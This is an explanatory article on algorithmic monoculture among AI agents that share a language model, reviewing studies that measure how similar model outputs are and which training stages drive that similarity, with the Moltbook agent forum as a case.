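# Algorithmic monoculture in populations of AI agents that share a language model

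## What does it mean for agents to share a model?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm or on closely related ones. For AI agents, the algorithm is usually a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Only a few companies train the leading models, but many people and firms run agents on them. Two agents with different owners, names and jobs can therefore run on the same model, and may produce the same phrase, opinion or mistake even if neither has read the other's output.

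The term "algorithmic monoculture" goes back to a 2021 paper by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who studied what happens when competing firms screen job applicants with the same algorithm. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop over a wide area, so that one disease can destroy the whole harvest.

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model plus the software around it, which supplies tools, memory and a way to act. The software combines everything the agent should take into account into one long input. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token at random, weighted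 by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until a reply or command is complete. If the output is a command, such as to search the web or post a comment, the software carries it out, adds the result to the input and runs the model again.

Two agents may have any of the following parts in common.

| Part | What it is | When two agents share it |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The trained language model that produces every word | Their operators picked the same model |
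| Platform instructions | Text and scripts that explain how to use a site or tool | They use the same site or agent software |
| Persona file | The operator's text on the agent's identity, interests and manner | One person runs both, or two people kept the same template |
| Memory | Notes that the agent saves and reads again later | Seldom, unless one agent began as a copy of the other |
| What it reads | Posts, web pages, search results | They open the same page or feed |

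The model consists of numbers, called weights, that are set by training and don't change when the agent runs. The other four parts reach the model as input. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) formally describes an algorithmic player as a mapping from inputs to probabilities over answers. The same model with the same input always yields the same probabilities, but the answers can still differ because the lottery draws each one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the lottery is. If an operator turns the randomness off, two copies with identical input always give the same answer.

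Even exact copies may disagree when their inputs differ. Reid and colleagues warn that a small change of phrasing or spelling can sharply alter how an agent performs. So saying that agents share a model describes only one part out of five, and how far that part outweighs the others has to be measured. A useful starting point is the model's prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers before the agent has read anything from other agents.

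### Copies, relatives and strangers

Agents share a model most closely when they are copies, meaning that they run on identical weights. Two people who subscribe to the same commercial model ordinarily get copies, since the company serves both from the same weights. According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation that runs several agents also usually uses copies, because a single model is cheaper to maintain and easier to predict than a mixture. However, two agents with the same product name may run on different versions, because developers update their models.

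Agents can also run on different models that descend from one pretrained model. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, which produces a pretrained model that continues any text it is given. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and tends to give some kinds of answer rather than others. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, so one starting point can lead to many variants with different weights. Reid and colleagues imagine a fraud-detection system whose five agents have different tasks but are all variants of one model. A model's name may not show which pretrained model it came from. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released several smaller models under its own name, some made from Meta's Llama models and others from Alibaba's Qwen models, by training them further on output from its larger model, R1.

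(The vocabulary is a trap here. Many papers call the pretrained model the "base model", while Reid and colleagues use that phrase for whatever model an agent runs on. "Underlying model" will mean the latter from here on, and "pretrained model" the former.)

Models from different developers are the loosest case because they have no weights in common, but there are still reasons to expect them to resemble each other. Reid and colleagues point to similar architecture, overlapping training data such as Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), and similar post-training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers are used to train the model. Ballestero and colleagues likewise start from the observation that many models learned from similar text and share many design features. These similarities don't establish how strong the resemblance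 is or which of them contributes most to it.

### Common cause and contagion

Suppose two pupils both write in an exam that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1684, when the right year is 1648. They may have learned it from the same textbook, which has a misprint, or one may have copied from the other. The answer sheets look the same in either case, so a teacher who wants to know which happened needs other evidence, such as whether the pupils sat in the same room, whether one could see the other's sheet, and who wrote the date first. If pupils in another town with the same textbook also write 1684, copying cannot be the reason they match the first two.

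A shared textbook is a common cause, a source that makes people (or agents) alike without contact between them. Copying is contagion, the spread of a behavior or theme from one agent to another through what the second one reads. Contagion between agents works through the input and does not change the weights. Its effect can persist if the second agent saves what it read to its memory.

Reid and colleagues make the same distinction in their list of ways that groups of agents fail. They use "monoculture collapse" for failures that come from how the system was specified, and "conformity bias" for those that come from agents influencing one another as they interact. The difference matters when choosing a fix, because separating the agents prevents conformity bias but doesn't change how the system was specified.

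Two complications make similar behavior harder to explain in agents than in pupils. One is that the explanations can apply at the same time. An agent whose model already favors a certain phrase will very likely use it after reading it in another agent's post, and would very likely have used it anyway. To tell whether the post had any effect, an observer needs to know how likely the agent was to use the phrase without seeing the post, or at least how similar agents behave when they haven't seen it.

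A shared model is only one of several possible reasons why agents behave alike. Shared platform instructions, a persona template, or a news story that many agents read on the same morning can also make them alike without any contact between them. Ruling out contagion therefore doesn't show that the model is the cause. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found little sign that agents on one forum adapted to each other, and concluded that each agent's course seems to come from its "underlying model or initial prompt". That conclusion doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt.

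### The agreement rate

To say how alike two agents are, it helps to have a number. The agreement rate is the probability that two independent draws, one from each agent, give the same answer. To compute it, take each possible answer, multiply the probability that the first agent gives it by the probability that the second agent gives it, and add up the products:

agreement rate = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

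Ballestero and colleagues define the agreement between two agents as the inner product of their probability distributions over answers, p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ, where p₁ is the first agent's probability of giving answer 1, q₁ is the second agent's, and so on through all n answers. They call this self-agreement when both draws come from the same model with the same input.

Imagine that an operator asks a model to finish the sentence "Time is a ..." with one word. The model answers "river" 80% of the time, "thief" 10% of the time, and each of ten other words 1% of the time. Two copies that get the same request agree with probability

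0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 10 × (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.651,

or 65.1%. If the model had spread its answers evenly over the twelve words, the rate would have been one in twelve, about 8%.

If 1,000 copies each answer in isolation, about 800 will say "river", give or take a couple of dozen, and about 100 will say "thief". The large majority for "river" comes from the prior the copies share, though someone who saw the answers on a forum could easily mistake it for a fashion that had spread through the population. In this population, 80% is the share of copies that give the most popular answer, and 65.1% is the chance that two copies picked at random give the same answer.

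The same arithmetic works for different models. Suppose a second model outputs "thief" half the time, "river" 30% of the time, and each of the same ten words 2% of the time. Its agreement rate with the first model is 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.002, or 29.2%, even though their most common answers differ. A third model that always outputs "river" agrees with the first 80% of the time, more often than the first agrees with its own copies. A high agreement rate between two agents therefore doesn't prove that they run on the same model, because two different models may strongly favor the same answers.

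Researchers often cannot see a model's probabilities, so they estimate the rate by asking the same question many times and counting matching answers. Ballestero and colleagues asked each model each question 50 times, with no memory between queries, and calculated the share of pairs of answers that matched, without pairing any answer with itself. If a model answered "river" 40 times, "thief" five times and five other words once each, the estimate would be 64.5%.

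They also had to decide which answers count as the same, and merged spelling variants, plurals and alternative names before counting. Such choices can raise the rate and are practical only for short answers. Whole posts or essays almost never match word for word, so comparing them takes a looser measure of similarity.

Nothing in the example rewards the copies for matching or differing. Ballestero and colleagues call similarity under that condition primary monoculture. They call it strategic monoculture when agents raise or lower their similarity because a reward depends on it.

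### Moltbook

Much of the evidence on large agent populations comes from a single internet forum for AI agents, Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. It copies Reddit's layout, with topic communities (called "submolts"), threaded comments and votes. Officially, only agents post, but people can read the site.

An owner signs an agent up by telling it to read a file on the site. The programmer Simon Willison explains that this builds on "skills", bundles of written instructions and optional scripts that extend OpenClaw, the open-source program on which most Moltbook agents run. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skill file guides the agent through registration, and that the owner typically proves ownership with a public post on social media. The agent then wakes on a schedule, reads the feed, decides whether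 to post, comment or vote, and goes dormant again. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) puts the interval at four hours or more, while Schlicht has said it is about 30 minutes. The owner controls the agent mainly through its persona file, called SOUL.md in OpenClaw.

All five parts of an agent are thus present on the forum, and every agent that joins in the usual way has read the same skill file. The other parts vary. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and open-source systems among the underlying models. It estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that people steer 15 to 20% of the active posters to some degree. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) cautions that its dataset gives no way to tell whether a given agent acts alone or has a person directing it. One person can also own many agents. In February 2026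 the security firm Wiz found an exposed database in which 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and brought Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr into its AI division. Digital Today reported that within days, new terms of service made users fully responsible for what their agents do. The forum is still running, and at the end of March it reported about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), last revised in October, analyzes more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from roughly 185,000 active agents.

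Public crawls of the forum do not record which model each agent runs on, which makes monoculture harder to study there. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) treats this as a basic limit of the archive it uses, and the crawl that Goyal and colleagues analyze also lacks the agents' prompts. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) describes the typical account as running on Claude or GPT, but outsiders cannot check this for individual agents.

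*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) searched the self-introductions of 10,465 agents for model names to try to identify which models they ran on. About a third of the agents got a label, but for 2,359 of them the label was "OpenClaw", which is the name of the software, not the model. The other 1,314 labeled agents, about one in eight of all the agents, were matched to a model family, including 1,014 to Claude and 35 to GPT. Even these labels are uncertain, since an agent can mention Claude in a greeting without running on it.

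## How similar are the answers of one model, and of different models?

Outsiders can't see which model a Moltbook agent runs on, so the clearest measurements come from outside the forum. Researchers ask a known model the same question many times, or ask many known models the same question, and compare the answers. Each request starts with an empty memory and no copy can read another's answers, which rules out contagion. Any similarity must come from the models or the question. Most of these tests also leave out the persona files, saved notes and feeds that working agents use, so the results apply to the models alone.

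### Short answers

Similarity is easiest to measure when answers are a word or two long, because two answers either match or don't. In November 2025 Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name one item in each of twelve categories, including cities, colors, flowers, months, positive numbers and professional athletes. They randomly split the people into three groups and gave the models three corresponding sets of instructions. Only the "picking" condition, which just required valid answers, measures primary monoculture. In the other two conditions, people could earn a bonus, in one for matching another person's answer and in the other for avoiding it.

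In that condition, two copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time on average, two different models 36%, and two people 14%. People choosing at random would agree about 8% of the time on a month and about 4% on a letter of the alphabet, so the human figure reflects some shared favorites.

The average for copies hides a wide range:

| Who answered | Agreement rate | Different answers among 50 |
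|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-8B, the most varied model | 28% | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 4.6 |
| Gemma3-27B, the least varied model | 92% | 1.4 |

Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, gave the same answer in nearly all of its 50 attempts at a typical question. Even the most varied model's answers matched one another twice as often as different people's answers did.

Which model figure to compare with the human one depends on the purpose. Asking one model 50 times is a bit like asking one person 50 times and wiping their memory after each answer, so little variety is expected. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and gives 36% for models and 14% for people, though the 36% may be somewhat high because several of the 16 models come from the same developers. But a thousand agents running on one model are one respondent asked a thousand times, so predicting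 their behavior requires the figure for copies of the same model.

Ballestero and colleagues also kept the human sample narrow, recruiting only fluent English speakers in one country, because culture affects which answers come to mind. People from around the world would probably have agreed with each other even less.

The wording of the request also affects how similar the answers are. The two conditions with a bonus told the models to "think thoroughly" and the picking condition did not, so Ballestero and colleagues repeated the picking condition with that instruction on the 14 models still available. Agreement between copies of the same model fell from 57% to 45%, and agreement across all pairs of models fell from 35% to 26%. Some of the original similarity therefore came from models giving the first likely answer, but the lower figures are still well above the human 14%.

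### Longer answers and embedding similarity

To compare whole posts or essays, researchers usually use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Training arranges the vectors so that texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

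The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, as the agreement rate does with two lists of probabilities. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, the two-entry vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.

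The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They started from a public log of chatbot conversations and extracted about 26,000 requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens from sampling.

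To measure how much a model repeats itself, the researchers averaged the similarity of every pair among its 50 answers to the same request. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers use the term "Artificial Hivemind" for both the repetition within one model and the similarity between models.

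The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o, although three different companies built these models. Some answers shared exact wording. Asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth, which is less surprising because both come from Alibaba.

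Jiang and colleagues print the similarity figures for different models as percentages, 71% to 82%, but these are cosine similarities. A cosine of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of the content is the same or that the models agree 82% of the time, and it can't be compared with the 36% that Ballestero and colleagues found for short answers.

Embedding similarity is also a rough guide to what a reader would notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of answers to requests from the same collection, after editing some of the answers to vary their form. Three people rated each pair, first for overall similarity and later for meaning and form separately. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it only two out of five overall, with three for meaning and one for form. The two answers defined things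 differently, and one was much longer.

Across all the pairs, embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, where 1 means that the two rank the pairs in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model gave a higher correlation, 0.61. For form, the correlation of whole-text similarity with the ratings was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero. People judged form largely by lists, headings and length, which hardly affect an embedding. A high score therefore mostly shows that two texts share a subject and say broadly similar things about it. The main dispute over the Hivemind paper begins with the fact that two answers to the same request already share a subject.

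### How much of the similarity comes from the question?

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the random pairs are far too dissimilar to be a fair comparison. One of their examples pairs a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request would look alike next to that pair, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a fairer baseline is a pair of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

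They measured this with answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, and sorted the answers by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and they compared answers from different groups. This is slightly circular, since the same embeddings determine both the groups and the similarity. So for 15 requests, they had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 answers per request and assign each answer to one core idea using only the text.

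Pairs of answers to the same request that had different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, compared with 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. Responding to the same request therefore accounts for most of the increase from 0.11 to 0.8, even when the ideas differ. Similarity exceeded 0.8 in 32% of the different-idea pairs by the first method and 20% by the second.

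An effect remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That share is 1.9 times the 32% and 3.1 times the 20%. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the convergence is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested.

The stricter comparison may overcorrect, because models wrote all of the different-idea answers. If models share a way of writing that people don't, those answers will also be more similar to each other, and the correction will remove some of the similarity it should count. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only a matching set of human answers could settle the question.

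An average near 0.8 is also hard to interpret because it doesn't show whether answers differ in their ideas or only in their wording. Suppose that two answers with the same idea score 0.85 on average and two with different ideas score 0.70. A model whose answers share an idea in two thirds of pairs would then average 0.80. A model that always had the same idea, but phrased it more freely, could also average 0.80. This difference matters for a population of agents, which would have some variety of ideas with the first model and none with the second.

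#### The river of time

The most famous example in the Hivemind paper is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and reported that they formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found the two-dimensional plot misleading. In their data, the two plotted dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model. When they applied three clustering methods to the full embeddings, they found more than two clusters with each method.

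In the most direct check, which used no embeddings, Claude Fable 5 read all 750 answers and noted what each compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other comparisons were rarer, including fire, trains, glaciers and candles. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Those answers came mostly from five models and contained many of the rarer comparisons. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

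This corrects the description, but the answers are still concentrated. If 85.1% of them use the river, two picked at random will both use it about 72% of the time (0.851 × 0.851), even though they usually come from different models. The answers in the data from Jiang and colleagues were even more concentrated. The river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, and the many other images were also rare.

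Time is an unusually uniform topic, however. Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen eleven others in advance, including love, silence, travel and the internet, and within single models, answers about time were the most alike of all twelve. Across the twelve topics, a topic's most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify, so a typical topic has a clear favorite but not the near-unanimity seen with the river.

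The two papers also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues call for training-based solutions, but Schaeffer and colleagues think these are premature because rewording the request already increases the measured variety of answers.

For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers from all 25 models, picked out the 50 that were most alike, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. They compared this with one, the count they would expect if each model gave its own distinct kind of answer. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the count would be about 22 if answers did not depend on which model wrote them. The observed average is closer to the first figure than to the second, but it is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the count would be for 25 varied human writers who each answered 50 times.

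The dispute lacks human answers to compare with the models' answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that makes the same comparison may just be following human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests, but they suspected that chatbots had written most of the answers and did not use them.

### Comparisons with people

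Tests of creativity allow a fairer comparison, because people and models can take the same test. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three such tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison used one model from each of seven developers, so that similarity between related models would not inflate the result. In the first test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. In the second, they start from a given word and write up to 20 more, each prompted by the one before. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

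One by one, the models did about as well as the people. They scored slightly higher for originality on the first and third tests and slightly lower on the second. As a group they were much more alike. Wenger and Kenett report distances, and subtracting these from 1 gives the average similarity between two different models and between two different people:

| Test | Two models | Two people |
|---|---|---|
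| Uses for an object | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Chain of associated words | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.34 | 0.18 |

(These numbers come from a different embedding model than the one Jiang and colleagues used, so only the gap between the columns is informative.)

The people answered the same tests as the models, so a shared topic cannot explain the gap. This answers the main objection to the Hivemind paper, at least for this kind of task. Shared phrasing is a more serious rival explanation. With Wenger and Kenett's first wording, models described uses at greater length than people did, and longer answers can look more alike. They adjusted the instructions until the lengths roughly matched, then ran a stricter version that counted only one-word uses. The models' answers were still more alike than the people's, but the gap in similarity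 shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. Wenger and Kenett conclude that the substance of the answers makes the difference. The remaining gap supports them, but the shrinkage suggests that form contributed more to the original gap than they allow.

Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they worried that some participants had used chatbots to write their answers. They removed twelve participants who answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks, and compared the rest with data that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common. Human answers varied about as much in both datasets. Any remaining chatbot-written answers would make people look more like models, and the gap between them look smaller than it is.

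Different models' lists had far more words in common than different people's, which accounts for part of the similarity. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites another study of the third test, in which models asked for unrelated words included "ocean" in more than 90% of their lists.

It is less clear whether models from one developer resemble each other more than models from different developers do. Wenger and Kenett compared five of Meta's Llama models on the object test and found an average distance of 0.441, against 0.445 for unrelated models, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their revised study, published in a journal in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, found more pronounced similarity among models from the same company, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*.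 The large difference that Ballestero and colleagues found, 58% against 36%, is between identical weights and different ones, and models of different sizes from one family have different weights.

### Shared ideas, separate styles

Although different models give similar answers, a trained classifier can easily identify which model wrote a given text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five 2024 chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

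Related models were harder to tell apart. The classifier was right 59.8% of the time for four sizes of one Qwen model, compared with 25% for guessing. When the answers came from a single model under two different sampling settings, it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The differences it detects therefore depend on the weights, as one would expect if each model has its own tendencies and all its copies share them.

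Sun and colleagues then altered the texts to find out what distinguishes the models. Shuffling the words of each answer into random order barely lowered the accuracy, so the classifier can identify a model largely from which words it uses and how often. Given only the first token, the classifier was right about half the time. Typical openings such as "Certainly!" or "According to the text" differ from model to model. For a set of four smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were told to write one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they were told to avoid lists and bold type.

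This finding and the Hivemind results can both hold for the same set of answers, because the two kinds of study measure different things. A classifier needs only a small difference that recurs reliably, just as a teacher who dictates one sentence to thirty pupils can still tell the sheets apart by the handwriting. An embedding mostly reflects the content and captures very little of such differences.

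Qiu and colleagues tested this directly by applying 25 measures to the same answers. They collected at least 30 usable answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended requests. For every measure they computed three average distances: between answers from the same model to the same request, between answers from different models to the same request, and between answers drawn at random from the whole collection. They combined the three into one score:

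N = (random − different models) / (random − same model)

N is 1 if two models' answers are as close to each other as each model's own answers are to one another, and 0 if they are as far apart as random answers to random requests. The distances between models and within one model both come from answers to the same request, so the similarity that the request creates affects both. This avoids much of the problem with the original Hivemind comparison.

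For embedding similarity the three distances were 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 for different models and 0.101 for the same model. So N is 0.719 / 0.794, or about 0.91, and by this measure changing the model hardly matters. Other measures gave very different results:

| What the measure compares | N |
|---|---|
| General meaning (embedding of the whole text) | 0.91 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
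| Longest shared sequence of words | 0.51 |
| Shared short phrases | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.24 |
| Type of opening | 0.12 |
| Type of closing | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues write that models "say similar things in different words". The sentence-by-sentence measure of content deserves the most weight because it tracked human judgments of meaning better than the whole-text embedding did. Its value of 0.81 still indicates that models share a good deal of content.

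To write an answer, a model chooses a main idea, the supporting points and their order, the wording, and whether to use a list or end with an offer of further help. Two models may nearly always choose the same main idea and still differ reliably in the other choices. Over a few hundred words, those small differences add up, and a classifier can tell with near certainty which model wrote the answer.

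Ideas and style aren't entirely separate. Sun and colleagues had another language model paraphrase or translate the answers, which replaces most of the original wording. A classifier trained on the results still identified the original model more than 90% of the time, and it remained well above chance on summaries. The content must also differ between models, for example in how much detail they give. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended toward long explanations and Claude toward short, direct answers, and a paraphrase keeps some of that difference. Two models can therefore express the same main idea but differ in how much they say about it.

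Whether a population of agents appears varied can therefore depend on what is measured. On a forum with agents on five different models, the posts may vary in tone and layout while most of the agents make the same few points. Differences in style are weak evidence that the agents would have different ideas.

### Are models becoming more alike?

These figures may soon be out of date, because developers replace their models quickly. Patel and colleagues looked for a trend over time in 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave each model the object-uses test and the 100 requests from the Hivemind paper, sorted the models into nine periods by release date, and measured the average embedding distance between models from different providers within each period.

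On the object test, the distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the Hivemind requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that no single model drove the trend, the study repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time choosing one model per provider at random in each period. The distance fell every time, so the direction of the trend is reliable, but the change is small for everyday requests. Each model answered each request only once, so the study cannot show whether models also began to repeat themselves more.

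Qiu and colleagues had many answers from each model, so they could measure similarity both within a model and between models. They followed five families of mostly open models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, with one release per family per year from 2024 to 2026. Across these releases, a model's own answers became more similar on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less similar on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, especially in wording, detailed content and the way they open and close an answer.

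The two studies are compatible. Patel and colleagues measured similarity in general meaning, and Qiu and colleagues also found that different models grew closer in that respect. In these five families, the answers of different models have become more alike in general meaning but less alike in detail, while the answers of copies of a single model have become more alike in both meaning and detail.

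## Where does the similarity come from?

A model's most common answers come from its training, which developers carry out in stages. After pretraining, the first stage is usually instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify as correct, such as solutions to math problems.

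Researchers disagree about which training stage makes the answers less varied. Some argue that pretraining already makes a model more likely to give certain answers and that later stages only bring out this tendency. Others argue that preference tuning is responsible, because raters like familiar text. Much of the evidence comes from OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1. Both are open model families whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage.

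### Similarity after each stage

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave the 100 requests from the Hivemind study to four models at three points in their training. As in that study, they averaged the embedding similarity among 50 answers to each request. (In the names, 8B means eight billion weights.)

| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
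|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Most of the similarity was already present after instruction tuning, before the models were trained on comparisons between answers. The requests that got the most uniform answers at one training stage nearly always got the most uniform answers at the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

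Fortier and colleagues call the later increases in similarity modest, which fits OLMo 3 better than Tülu 3. If variety is one minus similarity, preference tuning removed about a seventh of the remaining variety in the OLMo 3 models, but about a third in the Tülu 3 models. The starting level is also hard to interpret, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request score about 0.70 even when their ideas differ. At a score of 0.706, ideas could still vary a good deal.

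The table has no column for pretrained models because they can't reliably follow a request. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether instruction tuning created the similarity or revealed similarity that was already there.

### Teaching a model to write metaphors

To find out, Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned the pretrained 8B Llama 3.1 themselves. They used 950 general examples that contained no requests for metaphors and 30 that did. The answers to those 30 all had the form "X is a Y". None of them dealt with the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), so they taught the model how to phrase a metaphor but not which image to use for these topics.

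The tuned model still used some images more often than others. In 100 metaphors per topic, its most common images were a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt, a map for language and a compass for hope. On average, the top image appeared in 39% of the answers. With a different sentence pattern, "Like Y, X is ...", the most common images were similar but less dominant.

The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic to the examples and repeated the tuning from the start. How well the model learned each metaphor depended on how common its image already was.

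| Image in the added example | Share of answers that used it after tuning |
|---|---|
| The model's most common image | 48% to 92%, depending on the topic |
| Its sixth most common image | 1% to 12% |
| A food image, such as time as a sandwich | 0% |

Training on an example with the most common image raised that image's average share from 39% to 69%. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and never to a sandwich. It started using the sandwich comparison only when the training set included five to seven copies of the example, whereas one copy was enough for the river. The researchers mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but updating all the weights gave similar results.

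Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a model's favorites but not introduce new ones. Their experiment with repeated copies supports the weaker claim that a new image needs more repetition than a familiar one. Even the "single" example was used about 14 times, because training repeated the whole set. Ordinary tuning sets can contain millions of examples and could easily repeat an unusual image often enough for a model to learn it.

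#### Pretrained models with the right prompt

A more direct test skips the tuning. A pretrained model can complete a sentence such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is ...", and the completions that Fortier and colleagues got this way were fairly varied. They became more uniform when the prompt began with three well-known metaphors on other subjects. They were most uniform when it began like a chatbot's reply, with "Sure! Happy to help." In that last condition, the pretrained models of three developers had these favorites:

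| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | OLMo 3 7B (Allen Institute) | Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Before any assistant training, all three models used the same image for doubt and the same image for language. Their images for hope differed but were closely related: a light, a candle and a lighthouse.

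The favorites also shift with the prompt. In a further test, the river appeared in 82% of the metaphors about time when the prompt's examples were familiar, but in only 27% when they were less conventional. Tuning can also change the favorite. The pretrained OLMo 3 model used the thief most often, yet in all the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from the tuned OLMo 3 models, time is a river. Pretraining seems to leave a model with several likely images, and later training or the prompt determines which one appears most often.

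The chatbot phrase may bring out habits that the model learned from human writing, or it may lead the model to imitate the chatbot output that is common in recent web text. If the model is imitating chatbots, some of the "pretrained" favorites would come from the post-training of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge. Imitation probably doesn't explain all of the similarity, since the well-known metaphors made answers more uniform without any chatbot phrase.

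The chat format can reduce variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that models give more similar answers to open-ended requests when the prompt contains the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. This happens even at a high sampling temperature.

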